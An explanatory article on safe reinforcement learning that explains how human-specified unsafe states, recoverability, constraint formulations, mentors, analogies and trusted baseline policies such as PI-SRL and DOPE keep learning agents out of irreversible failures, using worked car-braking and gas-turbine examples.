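# Human-defined safe and unsafe regions in reinforcement learning: the methods and the assumptions they rest on

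## What does it mean to define safe and unsafe regions for a learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Researchers have applied it to games, robots, data-centre cooling and healthcare. Errors in a simulator waste only computing time, but some errors on a real robot or in a real power plant cause irreversible damage. Safe reinforcement learning addresses this problem, and in one family of its methods people specify in advance which situations the agent may enter and which it may not.

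The usual mathematical description of the task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each time step, the agent observes the state and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything that matters for what happens next. For a car driving towards a wall, the state has to include speed as well as distance, because a car 20 metres from the wall can stop in time at walking pace but not at motorway speed.

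A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of the rewards rₜ over all steps t, each weighted by γᵗ so that later rewards count for less. It usually starts without knowing the transition function or the rewards, so it explores by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. In a common method, the agent usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally takes a random one. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a helicopter learning to hover this way may crash constantly, because the method ignores how risky an action is.

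### The car and the wall

An unsafe state is one that the designer says the agent must never enter. A violation is one entry into such a state, during training or later use. Designers can often name these states easily. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives the examples of a robot that hits itself or its surroundings at high speed, a car on the wrong side of the road, and a patient whose blood glucose spikes.

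Suppose the car can only accelerate or brake, it is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and full braking slows it by 8 m/s every second. Stopping from speed v with deceleration b takes a distance of v²/2b, which here is 400/16, or 25 metres. If the car is 20 metres from the wall, it has not yet hit anything, so a list of forbidden states that contains only collisions does not include its current state. But even if it brakes fully from that moment, it reaches the wall about 1.4 seconds later at roughly 9 m/s, so no action can prevent the collision.

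A recoverable state is one from which some sequence of actions still avoids every unsafe state. The car's state is recoverable if its distance to the wall is at least v²/2b. At 20 metres, it is recoverable only at speeds up to about 17.9 m/s. Thomas and colleagues call a state irrecoverable if it is not itself a violation but every possible sequence of actions eventually leads to one. They do not ask the engineer to identify these states, because that would require knowledge of how the system moves.

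A list of forbidden states is not enough. As *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) explains, the practitioner chooses the unsafe states, and the dynamics then determine which of the remaining states are irrecoverable. If ice limits a car's braking to 2 m/s², its stopping distance from 20 m/s rises from 25 metres to 100, so more states are irrecoverable even though the designer's list hasn't changed. The extremes are easy to classify. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) contrasts a car at 80 km/h one metre from the curb, which is irrecoverable, with one a kilometre away, which is safe. Placing the boundary between them requires knowledge of the brakes and the road.

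In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) simulated a gas turbine in which more fuel means more power but also a "humming" in the combustion chamber that can wreck the machine. They counted any step with a reward below −1 as fatal. In many states, the current reward was well above that floor but a fatal step was already unavoidable. By their equations, for example, the reward is about 3.3 with fuel at 0.95 and humming at 3. Even if the controller then cuts fuel as fast as the rules allow, the humming climbs to 5.4, 9.2 and 14.7 over the next three steps, and on the third the reward falls to about −5.9. Cutting fuel more slowly makes the humming grow faster.

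Hans and colleagues also called a state "critical" if it is not yet lost but at least one available action is fatal or leads to a lost state. The car at 26 metres and 20 m/s is in a critical state. It stops with a metre to spare if it brakes now, but if it coasts for a tenth of a second, it has 24 metres left and needs 25. Because safety in a critical state depends on the action taken, many methods assess state-action pairs rather than states alone.

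The vocabulary in this literature is inconsistent and can mislead. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, note that some authors call any state that is not yet a failure "safe", while others reserve the term for states from which the system can keep avoiding failure. In their example, a robot that has stumbled and can no longer be saved, but is not yet lying on the ground, is "safe" under the first definition. They prefer "viable" for what is called a recoverable state here, as does *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021).

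Chance complicates the definition. If a gust of wind or a patch of oil can always turn up, perhaps no action sequence is certain to avoid a crash, in which case no state is strictly recoverable. Eisele and colleagues therefore count a state as viable if some policy keeps the system out of failure for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer picks T and δ. They use a finite T because, with unbounded noise, they cannot guarantee safety over an infinite future.

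The safe set is the collection of states, or state-action pairs, that a method currently treats as permitted. It may be wrong, because recoverability depends on the environment and not on what the method permits. A method keeps the agent safe only if its safe set contains nothing irrecoverable and the agent can always stay inside it. If the set is too large, a car can hit a wall. If it is too small, the agent performs worse. For example, a car that may never come within 60 metres of a wall avoids hitting it but cannot park.

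### Hard and soft constraints

After naming the unsafe states, the designer must decide how strictly the agent has to avoid them. A hard constraint allows no violations, while a soft constraint allows some but limits the expected amount of violation.

The standard form of the soft version is the constrained Markov decision process, which García and Fernández trace to work by Eitan Altman in 1992. It adds to the ordinary process a cost function c(s, a) and a threshold d, and it asks for the policy that solves

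maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]  subject to  E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

The E denotes an average over all possible runs. Suppose a crash has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, a run ends at the first crash, and there is no discounting. With d = 0.01, a policy that crashes in one run out of a hundred satisfies the constraint. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that setting d to zero turns the same formula into a hard constraint. This is because costs that are never negative can average zero only if they are zero with probability 1.

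Several guarantees fall between these two. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common formulations, which differ mainly in whether the limit applies to a whole run or to every step, and whether it holds on average or with probability 1. Some of them convert into others. For instance, the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is never larger than the expected number of entries, so a designer who caps the expected number also caps the probability, though perhaps more tightly than necessary.

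*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) ranks safety constraints in three levels: those that always hold, those that hold with a stated probability, and those that the system only encourages. It puts limits on expected total cost in the weakest level. The probability in the middle level applies to each time step, so a violation can still be likely over a long run. If a constraint holds with probability 99.9% at each step and failures are independent, only about 37% of thousand-step runs finish without a violation.

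Soft constraints dominate research all the same, and for a practical reason. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes their appeal to the fact that they need no explicit model of the environment, since the agent learns about safety from experience. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, went as far as to propose constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration. García and Fernández are less happy with constrained criteria. The designer has to guess a threshold that is neither too loose nor too tight, and the constraint does not prevent fatal consequences in the short term. (Readers who go back to their survey should know that they use "hard constraint" for a limit on the expected return, which in the terms used here is soft.)

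Whether a constraint should be hard or soft depends on how serious a violation would be. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation is catastrophic, as with collisions, aircraft attitude and grid voltage. It recommends soft constraints in simulation, for preferences, or where the system can recover from a small overshoot. Hard constraints require an accurate model and a good deal of caution. Most methods that start from human-defined regions aim to satisfy hard constraints, either always or with high probability, and much of what they require from people follows from that aim.

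### Safety while learning and safety afterwards

A constraint can apply to the finished policy, the learning process, or both. García and Fernández's definition of the field includes all three cases because it covers "learning and/or deployment".

Consider the simplest remedy anyone would think of, a large fine for crashing. Thomas and colleagues worked out how large it must be, for an environment without randomness. Let the agent pay C at every step after a crash, forever. An agent that takes a fatal action can at best collect the highest reward, r_max, for the H steps that remain before the crash, and then it pays. An agent that stays in recoverable states collects at least the lowest reward, r_min, at every step. Staying safe is therefore always the better choice if

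C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

Here H is the longest possible delay between the moment a crash becomes unavoidable and the crash itself. A car with a top speed of 20 m/s needs up to 2.5 seconds to stop, so H is at most 25 steps of 0.1 seconds. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a penalty of about 0.29 per step is enough.

That number is surprisingly small, but it applies to the best possible policy, which the agent reaches, if at all, only after learning. An agent that cannot predict the consequences of its actions learns about the penalty only by incurring it. Thomas and colleagues therefore have their agent learn a model of the environment and use it to predict some crashes before they happen. In their experiments, this reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

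Whether such crashes show up in the results depends on what researchers measure. According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), many benchmarks compare only the return and cost of the final policy, so a car that crashed five hundred times during training can score the same as one that never crashed. Achiam and Amodei suggested averaging the cost over all of training instead. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated tasks released with that work, described the goal as a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. More recent work does count failures during training. Eisele and colleagues report at least a hundredfold reduction compared with established methods on a simulated cart-pole and a simulated walking robot. That is impressive for a simulation, but the remaining failures would still matter for a machine that can break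 only once.

Training can also be safe even when the policy it produces is unsafe. If something outside the policy stops the car every time it is about to hit the wall, the car never crashes during training, but the policy may never learn to brake. The car may then crash once that protection is removed at the end of training.

### What people can supply

The stopping distance was easy to calculate because the example gave a speed, a braking rate and a formula. A learning agent starts with none of these, and García and Fernández argue that without outside knowledge it would have to visit a bad state before it could label that state as bad. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) sorts earlier work by the knowledge each method assumes. The table lists the main kinds, using the car as an example.

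| What people supply | For the car | What it lets the agent do |
|---|---|---|
| A list of unsafe states | Any contact with the wall | Recognise a violation, whether in the world or in a prediction |
| A baseline policy, trusted to be safe but not expected to be the best | A cautious driving program that brakes very early | Act without crashing from the first step, and return to trusted behaviour when in doubt |
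| A watching human | An instructor with a second brake pedal | Try its own actions while the person replaces the dangerous ones |
| A hand-written model of the safety-relevant part of the environment | The braking rate and the rule v²/2b | Check before acting whether a way to stop would remain |
| An initial safe set, with a limit on how fast safety can change between nearby points | Low speeds far from the wall, and a cap on how much a little more speed can matter | Conclude that close neighbours of safe points are also safe, and extend the region outwards |

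A list of unsafe states specifies where the danger is but not how the car moves. The other inputs all add some of that knowledge, sometimes implicitly. If a baseline policy never crashes, every state it passes through is recoverable. An instructor has a feel for how long a car takes to stop. A model describes the car's motion explicitly, and a guard that checks each action against such a model generalizes the stopping-distance rule. The smoothness limit adds the least, only a bound on how wrong one can be a short way from a point already known to be safe.

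Even listing the unsafe states can be hard. A wall is easy to describe if the state includes the distance to it. But Rahtz and colleagues trained agents in an arena with edges they could fall off. The agents saw only colour images of 96 by 72 pixels, and it is not obvious how to write a rule that identifies the images in which the edge is too close. Rahtz and colleagues instead assumed that a person can recognise when a trajectory contains an unsafe state or is heading towards one.

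## Why must an agent be told anything about danger in advance?

An agent that is given only a list of unsafe states cannot be relied on to learn safely how its environment behaves, however careful its learning algorithm is.

### Two environments that look the same

Suppose an agent has two actions and does not know which of two environments it is in. In both, action a gives a reward of 0.5 and leaves the state unchanged. In the good environment, action b leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. In the bad environment, b breaks the machine and every later reward is 0.

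Until the learner tries action b, it sees the same thing in both environments, a reward of 0.5 each time it takes action a. Its choices can depend only on what it has seen, and perhaps on random numbers drawn the same way in both. The probability p that it tries b in the first half of a run of T steps is therefore the same in both environments. If the learner has a 90% chance of finding the good outcome in the good environment, it also has a 90% chance of breaking the machine in the bad one.

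In the good environment, an agent that has not tried b by the halfway point has lost 0.5 on each of the first T/2 steps, or T/4 in total. In the bad environment, an agent that has tried b by then earns at least T/4 less than one that always chooses a. If p is the probability that the agent tries b by the halfway point, its expected losses in the two environments are at least (1 − p)T/4 and pT/4. For any p, at least one of these is T/8 or more. More time does not help, because the loss grows in proportion to T.

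Theorists call this shortfall regret. They usually count a learner as successful if its regret is sublinear, meaning the average shortfall per step shrinks to zero as the run gets longer. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) uses a similar example, the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) had already noted that sublinear regret is impossible even if the agent knows its environment is one of a finite list.

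An agent that always chooses a is safe in both environments, but it cannot know this before its first step. If the two actions swapped names, that first step could be dangerous.

### Traps and ergodicity

A trap is a state, or a group of states, that the agent cannot leave and in which it does badly. Most theory on exploration assumes there are no traps. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) call an environment ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. A helicopter's environment is not ergodic, for example, because the helicopter cannot fly back to where it started after a crash. Moldovan and Abbeel complain that researchers present ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption although it rarely holds in practice.

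The standard guarantees require ergodicity because of how the algorithms explore. R-MAX, a well-known example, plans as if every poorly known transition carried a bonus equal to the highest possible reward, so the agent heads for whatever it has not yet tried. If the result is bad, the agent records that and goes back. Each mistake causes a detour of limited length, and there are only finitely many transitions to learn, so the detours hardly affect the average reward over a long run. If a mistake leads into a trap, however, the agent cannot go back and loses all the remaining reward.

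Other assumptions serve the same purpose less visibly. Many algorithms rely on someone resetting the agent to its starting point after each episode. Some analyses compare the agent with the best policy only on the states that the agent itself reached. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent that has gone to Hell then gets a perfect score, because every action there is equally bad.

Moldovan and Abbeel replaced ergodicity with a requirement that the agent can return to its starting state. Someone may recall the agent at a random moment, and a policy is δ-safe if some return policy would then bring it back with probability at least δ. This probability covers both chance and the agent's uncertainty about the dynamics, which they describe by a prior belief, a probability distribution over possible environments. The same return policy has to serve for all of these environments. If only one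 of two paths back is open, and each is equally likely to be the open one, a return policy that commits to one path succeeds with probability at most one half, even though a way back exists in either case.

Even deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore compute a lower bound on the probability of return, using the average dynamics under the agent's belief and a penalty for each uncertain transition. The agent may explore less than it safely could, but the guarantee holds if its belief is right.

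The test used a simulated Mars rover that could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could get trapped in craters. Over 15,000 steps on an area of 2 km by 1 km, ordinary exploration soon got stuck in a crater and reduced the uncertainty of the height map, measured as entropy, by 3,214. The reduction was 7,680 with δ set to 0.98 and 35,975 with δ at 0.70. The cautious rover therefore learned more, at least on this terrain, though few people would accept the 30% chance of losing a real rover that the lower setting allows. A version that used the average dynamics without the penalty did as badly as ordinary exploration. The rover also started with a good deal of information: a height map made from orbit, accurate to about a quarter of a metre, and which slopes it could climb.

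Moldovan and Abbeel also objected to defining safety by regions. An action with a small risk of ruin may be acceptable once but not a thousand times, so a list of permitted state-action pairs cannot express the limit. This objection does not apply when the agent may take no risk. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, they had allowed for a safe set written by experts where the state space is simple enough. For instance, experienced pilots can give the ranges of pitch, roll and speed from which a helicopter would land safely if its controls were shut off.

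### What breaks the deadlock

The two-environment argument depends on the agent having no evidence about b until it tries b, and no reason to prefer one guess about b to another. Different kinds of knowledge remove these conditions in different ways.

Giving the agent a safe action to fall back on provides no information about b. An agent that knows a is safe can choose it forever and survive in both environments, but it will then never collect the higher reward in the good one. A baseline policy, which the next section discusses, extends this idea from one action to a whole way of behaving.

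An agent can get information about danger by asking a mentor who knows the environment. The mentor answers b in the good environment and a in the bad one, so the data differ before the agent has risked anything. But if the mentor has to answer at every step, the agent saves the mentor no work. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) showed that, in general, the agent's questions cannot become rare while its total risk of catastrophe approaches the mentor's. Even if the mentor never causes a catastrophe and advice for one situation carries over to similar ones, any algorithm either keeps asking or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. The agent can achieve both goals if it knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting, where catastrophes don't occur.

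The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this positive result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. Their agent works out which action it would take by default, then finds the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is more than a set distance from the current one, the agent asks the mentor. Otherwise it takes the action. Its regret relative to the mentor and the number of questions it asks both grow no faster than about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of quantities that describe a state.

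With ten quantities, the exponent is 21/22, which gives about half a million questions for a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. The agent must also measure the similarity of states perfectly. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It matters because it shows that an agent can learn to do well without resets in an environment with traps.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised learner that leaves all exploration to a mentor. The mentor need not be especially good, because the learner can still come to outperform it.

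An agent with no one to ask can still learn about b through smoothness or analogies. If similar actions have similar results, the agent can try an action close to b that it already has reason to think is safe. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) combines smoothness with a requirement that the agent be able to return. Analogies let the agent generalize further, between situations that may be far apart but behave alike.

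### Abstaining from unfamiliar cases

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies how well an agent can do with a safe action and smoothness but no mentor. The setting is a contextual bandit, a decision problem in which the agent sees a description of each case, makes a choice and receives a reward, and its choice does not affect the next case. The agent can abstain, which always gives a reward of 0, or commit, which means running a pretrained policy. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be negative without limit. If the agent abstains, it does not find out what reward committing would have given.

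Each case is a point x in n-dimensional space, and the origin represents the policy's training conditions. Liaw and Plaut assume that committing at the origin has a positive reward and that a Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the expected reward can change with distance. Cases arrive independently from a fixed distribution, and the observed rewards are noisy.

If the reward for committing is 1 − L‖x‖, it falls steadily with distance from the origin. If the distribution of x also has such heavy tails that the average distance is infinite, any algorithm that always commits on the first round has infinite expected regret. This matters because standard bandit algorithms begin by trying every option once.

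The other result uses the two-environment argument again. Suppose every case lies at distance T from the origin. Committing always gives a reward of 1 in the first environment and 1 − LT in the second. If the agent ever commits, it loses LT − 1 in the second environment, and if it never does, it loses T in the first. A cautious agent cannot achieve sublinear regret here, because there is no nearby case to start from.

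Their algorithm works between these extremes. It draws a ball of radius ln T around the origin, divides it into small cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)), and abstains on everything outside. Within each cube it commits and keeps a running average of the rewards. It stops committing there for good once even an optimistic estimate, the average plus allowances for noise and for variation within the cube, is below zero. The expected regret is at most of the order of

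(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · Pr(‖x‖ ≥ ln T),

where σ² measures the noise. The last term is the price of abstaining on distant cases. For any fixed distribution the whole bound is sublinear, but it can be slow to take effect. For a million rounds in two dimensions, the ball has a radius of 13.8 and contains about 600,000 cubes.

The guarantee also has limits. Inside the ball the agent learns by committing, and a single mistake there can cause a loss of up to roughly L ln T. Liaw and Plaut regard such mistakes as bad but not catastrophic, because the agent can make up for them over a long enough run. They acknowledge that their model therefore excludes errors that could never be repaired, however long the run, and they suggest studying traps in future work. The algorithm also needs to know L and σ². Many machines, such as a car on a motorway, have no safe way of doing nothing.

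### Practising on analogous states

Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE) deals with traps. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020) introduce it in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* with the example of a tightrope walker who practises on a wire a few feet off the ground before crossing between two towers.

The environment has finitely many states and actions, and its transitions are random and unknown. The agent does know the rewards, and a negative reward marks a dangerous action, so it has a complete list of immediate dangers. It has to discover which other actions lead to them later. To do so, it relies on several further pieces of knowledge:

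- It has an initial safe set of state-action pairs within which it can move about freely and never be forced out.
- For any two state-action pairs, it knows which outcomes correspond and has an upper limit Δ on how much the probabilities of corresponding outcomes differ in total. A jump from one patch of ice might correspond to the same jump from another patch, with the landing point shifted.
- It knows a number τ such that every transition that can happen at all has probability at least τ. Without this, the agent could never be sure that it had seen every possible result of an action.
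- Whenever a safe action lies just outside the set it has verified, every step of some route back has an analogue inside that set, with Δ no larger than τ/4.

Roderick and colleagues also assume that travel between states within a connected safe region takes a reasonable time.

The agent plans the best route to its goal under favourable assumptions about what it does not know. If the whole route lies inside the verified safe set, the agent follows it. Otherwise, it finds the unverified actions on the route, practises analogous actions inside the safe set, and adds an unverified action to the set only when it can show there is a safe way back. It does not verify actions that are irrelevant to the goal.

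With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never takes a dangerous action over an unlimited run. This guarantee is much stronger than a limit on the risk at each step. The number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than the best safe policy is at most polynomial in the size of the problem and the other parameters. The best safe policy is chosen only from policies that always keep open a way back to the initial safe set, which excludes any policy that enters a region the agent could not leave, even a good one.

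Roderick and colleagues tested ASE in a grid world of islands surrounded by danger and in a platform game with sand, ice and concrete surfaces. ASE reached no unsafe states in either. Three ordinary exploration methods, which were also given the analogies, reached an average of 85, 915 and 5,016 unsafe states in the grid world and 83, 768 and 542 in the platform game. ASE also took far fewer poor steps than safe versions of the less selective methods. These results support the algorithm, but they give little evidence of how easily people could supply correct analogies for a real machine. If a designer treats wet concrete as equivalent to dry, an agent that has practised on the dry part can still slide off the edge when it reaches the wet part.

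### Making the mistakes in a simulator

Often, an agent should make its mistakes in a simulator, where crashes do no damage. A designer may know the laws of motion but not which states are irrecoverable, and the agent can find those states through thousands of simulated crashes.

A simulator is itself a form of prior knowledge, because someone had to write down, or estimate from data, what happens in it when the agent tries action b. If b leads to a reward in the simulator but to permanent failure in reality, practice makes the agent more likely to choose it. The simulator therefore has to be right about the dangers in particular. An error in the colour of a wall may not matter, but an error in how well the brakes work can cause a crash. Suppose an agent travelling at 20 m/s learns in a simulator with dry-road braking of 8 m/s² that it can start to brake 30 metres from the wall. It stops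 with 5 metres to spare. On ice, with braking of 2 m/s², the same policy hits the wall at nearly 17 m/s.

Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent trained in controlled settings, where every error is recoverable, will eventually meet situations that its training did not include. They add that learned models often behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations.

The simulator can be imperfect if the designer knows how wrong it might be. If the real braking rate is certain to be at least 2 m/s², a car that always allows 100 metres to stop from 20 m/s is safe on both surfaces. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) allows a simulator to serve as the starting model, but requires a known bound on its mismatch with reality and at least one policy that meets the safety constraint under every version of the dynamics within that bound.

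## How does a baseline policy keep exploration safe, and when does it fail?

An exploring agent can hand control to a trusted baseline policy when it reaches a state where it is no longer clear which actions are safe. Hans and colleagues used one in their gas-turbine simulation and called it a backup policy, while later papers call it a teacher or a policy prior. Many industrial plants already have a basic controller that could serve as the baseline, as long as it can bring the machine back from a critical state without a fatal step.

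For the turbine, Hans and colleagues wrote a baseline that raises the fuel if it is at or below 0.4 and lowers it otherwise. In their equations, each step multiplies the humming by twice the fuel level, down to a small minimum. The humming therefore dies down whenever the fuel is below 0.5, and this baseline always brings the fuel into that range.

A safety function determines when the agent needs the baseline. For each state and action, it estimates the lowest reward the agent would receive if it took that action and then followed the baseline. Suppose the fuel is at 0.8 and the humming at 1.5. Holding the fuel steady for one step gives a reward of about 2.4, far above the fatal threshold of −1. But if the baseline takes over after that step, the reward still falls to about −1.9 before the humming subsides. If the agent cuts the fuel at once, the lowest reward is about −0.1. The agent cannot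 calculate these numbers exactly, so it estimates them from the data it has collected.

Hans and colleagues tried the hand-written baseline and another learned from 324 recorded steps of a teacher's control. Neither experiment included a fatal step. The learned baseline was worse at recovering, so the safety function ruled out actions earlier than necessary and the agent explored a smaller area. That area apparently still included everything the best policy needed, since the data from it were enough to compute a policy with the optimal average reward of 1.166.

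### Exploring around a copy of the baseline

*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) extends the idea to tasks with continuous states and actions. Its algorithm, PI-SRL (Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning), treats unfamiliar states as dangerous and needs neither a list of unsafe states nor an estimate of how dangerous an action is.

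In the first stage, the agent copies the baseline into a store of cases. Each case consists of a state, the action to take there and an estimate of the return that follows. When the agent reaches a state s, it finds the nearest stored state sᵢ by Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance, and applies a risk function:

ϱ(s) = 0 if the smallest distance d(s, sᵢ) is below θ, and 1 otherwise.

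If a state is known (risk 0), the agent repeats the action of the nearest case. If it is unknown (risk 1), the baseline chooses the action, and the agent stores the state and that action as a new case. García and Fernández set the threshold θ to the average distance between consecutive states in a run of the baseline.

Putting the copy in control while the store fills up helps prevent crashes later. When García and Fernández instead recorded everything the baseline did in 100 simulated helicopter flights, they collected 600,000 cases, but the copy kept crashing because small copying errors added up and carried the helicopter into states the baseline had never visited. In PI-SRL, the copy makes these errors during the first stage, and the baseline adds cases where the copy strays. With a limit of 49,735 cases, the resulting copy flew without crashing.

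Exploration begins in the second stage. In a known state, the agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the stored action, so it usually tries something slightly different and occasionally something very different. In an unknown state, the baseline acts until the agent is back in a known one. The agent learns only from episodes whose total reward comes within 5% of the best so far. From these it computes, for each step taken in a known state,

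δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where V is the stored estimate of the return. If δ is positive, the step went better than expected, and the noisy action replaces the stored one. The agent also adds the unknown states it passed through, and it deletes the least used cases when the store is full. The known region therefore moves as the agent learns. In a car-parking task, the baseline took the long way round an obstacle. The agent first shortened that route, then found a shorter one on the other side, and eventually dropped the old route from its store.

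García and Fernández assume that the baseline can demonstrate the task safely and that, in unknown states, it can suggest actions that make a failure less likely and return the agent to known states. They also assume that its performance is far from optimal, since otherwise there would be little to learn. The safety of the second stage depends on how well the baseline acts in unknown states, but García and Fernández require only that its advice be safer than random exploration. Finally, they assume that nearby states call for similar actions and that similar actions in similar states have similar effects.

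They tested PI-SRL on four simulated tasks. The noise levels are not comparable between tasks, because the actions have different units.

| Task | What counts as a failure | At lower noise | Noise σ with the best return | Failures at that noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | Hitting a wall or the obstacle | None at 0 or 0.0009 | 0.09 | 78.8 on average in 500 trials |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Pole tilts more than 12 degrees, or cart leaves the track | Fewer failures, lower return | 0.00009 | 243 in the plotted runs of 12,000 trials each |
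| Hovering a helicopter | Crash | None at 0, 0.00009 or 0.0009 | 0.009 | A low number of crashes in 5,000 episodes |
| Managing a company | Bankruptcy | None at 0, 0.9 or 9 | 90 | A low number of bankruptcies in 100 episodes |

In every task, more noise improved the return up to a point, beyond which it only added failures. The helicopter's baseline policy averaged a return of about −78,000 per episode. With noise of σ = 0.0009, the agent averaged about −36,000 over 5,000 episodes without a crash. With ten times that noise, it reached about −15,000 but sometimes crashed. An evolutionary method that had won a 2009 competition on the same task scored slightly better than that but crashed significantly more often.

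PI-SRL was much less safe in the parking task, where about one trial in six ended in a collision even at the best setting. García and Fernández say that the method is completely safe only if it stops after the first stage. Otherwise, they say, the designer should start with very little noise and raise it until the policy is good enough or the damage is too great. If the first failure would destroy the machine, the designer cannot use damage as the signal to stop.

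### Where the assumptions break

A demonstration shows that the baseline is safe in the states it visits. Exploration takes the agent to other states, and the baseline has to keep the agent safe from there. For example, watching a cautious driver who never exceeds 50 km/h does not show whether they could recover from a skid at 100 km/h.

In the first stage of one parking test, García and Fernández copied the baseline while random disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.1 affected the steering. They then raised the standard deviation to 0.3 and set the exploration noise to zero. The car kept hitting the wall, even though the agent was taking no deliberate risks and the baseline had control in unknown states. With still larger disturbances, the car crashed in every episode.

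The helicopter experiments also tested worse starting policies for the second stage. When the stored policy crashed occasionally, the agent crashed more during learning but still reached a near-optimal policy. When the initial policy crashed in nearly every episode, the agent improved somewhat and then got stuck. The method can therefore work with a somewhat flawed starting policy if the user can accept the extra crashes.

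PI-SRL also assumes that a state's distance from the stored cases is a good guide to its danger, which it often isn't. Suppose the car needs 25 metres to stop from 20 m/s, and its state consists of its distance from the wall in metres and its speed in m/s. If the demonstrating driver does 20 m/s most of the time and the state is recorded every tenth of a second, most consecutive states are about 2 units apart, so θ is close to 2. If the driver starts to brake 26 metres from the wall, a car still doing 20 m/s at 24.5 metres is only 1.5 units from a stored case. PI-SRL treats its state as known, although a collision is already unavoidable. A car 60 metres from the wall at 10 m/s is in no danger, but PI-SRL treats its state as unknown because it is 10 units from the nearest case.

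A smaller θ would help with the car at 24.5 metres, but would require more cases and more frequent use of the baseline. The result also depends on the units. If the designer measured speed in km/h instead of m/s, differences in speed would count 3.6 times as much. García and Fernández warn that a badly chosen θ can make the agent mistake an unknown state for a known one. They used Euclidean distance only on tasks where it had already worked.

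Finally, the baseline must take over while the state is still recoverable. PI-SRL checks the state after the agent has reached it, so if one noisy action takes the agent from a known state to an irrecoverable one, the baseline takes over too late, however good it is. The safety function of Hans and colleagues avoids this problem, if its estimates are right, because it assesses the action before the agent takes it.

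The number of failures therefore depends on how close the known region lies to the unsafe states. In pole-balancing, the reward is highest when the pole is upright and the cart is centred, so learning moved the known region away from the unsafe states. Of the 243 failures at high noise, 126 occurred in the first 4,000 trials and 117 in the remaining 8,000. In parking, the shorter route passed closer to the obstacle, so learning moved the agent towards it. García and Fernández suggest adding a mechanism to detect known states that are one step from failure.

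### A budget for expected cost

PI-SRL's noise level affects how much risk the agent takes but does not limit that risk. A constrained Markov decision process limits the expected cost of an episode to a budget, and a baseline is safe in this sense if its expected cost is within that budget. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) uses such a baseline for problems with finitely many states and actions. It assumes that the agent knows the baseline's expected cost and that this cost is strictly below the budget.

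Simple arithmetic shows why it has to be strictly below. Suppose that before each episode the agent picks at random between the baseline, which costs 0.2 on average, and an untried policy that might cost 10. If the budget is 0.5, the share q of episodes that can go to the untried policy must satisfy

0.2(1 − q) + 10q ≤ 0.5, so q ≤ 0.3/9.8, or about 3%.

If the baseline cost 0.45, the agent could use the new policy in only about 0.5% of episodes, and if it cost exactly 0.5, in none. The share grows as the agent learns more. Once the agent has enough data to establish that the new policy costs at most 2, it can use that policy in about 17% of episodes. This example illustrates slack, the gap between the baseline's cost and the budget. DOPE depends on the same gap, but it does not divide episodes at random.

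DOPE, short for Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration, first runs only the baseline policy for a fixed number of episodes. The agent uses the data to estimate costs and transition probabilities, with an error margin for each. It then computes a new policy before every episode. To stay safe, it adds a penalty to the estimated cost of each state-action pair and requires the total to stay within the budget. The penalty shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried the pair.

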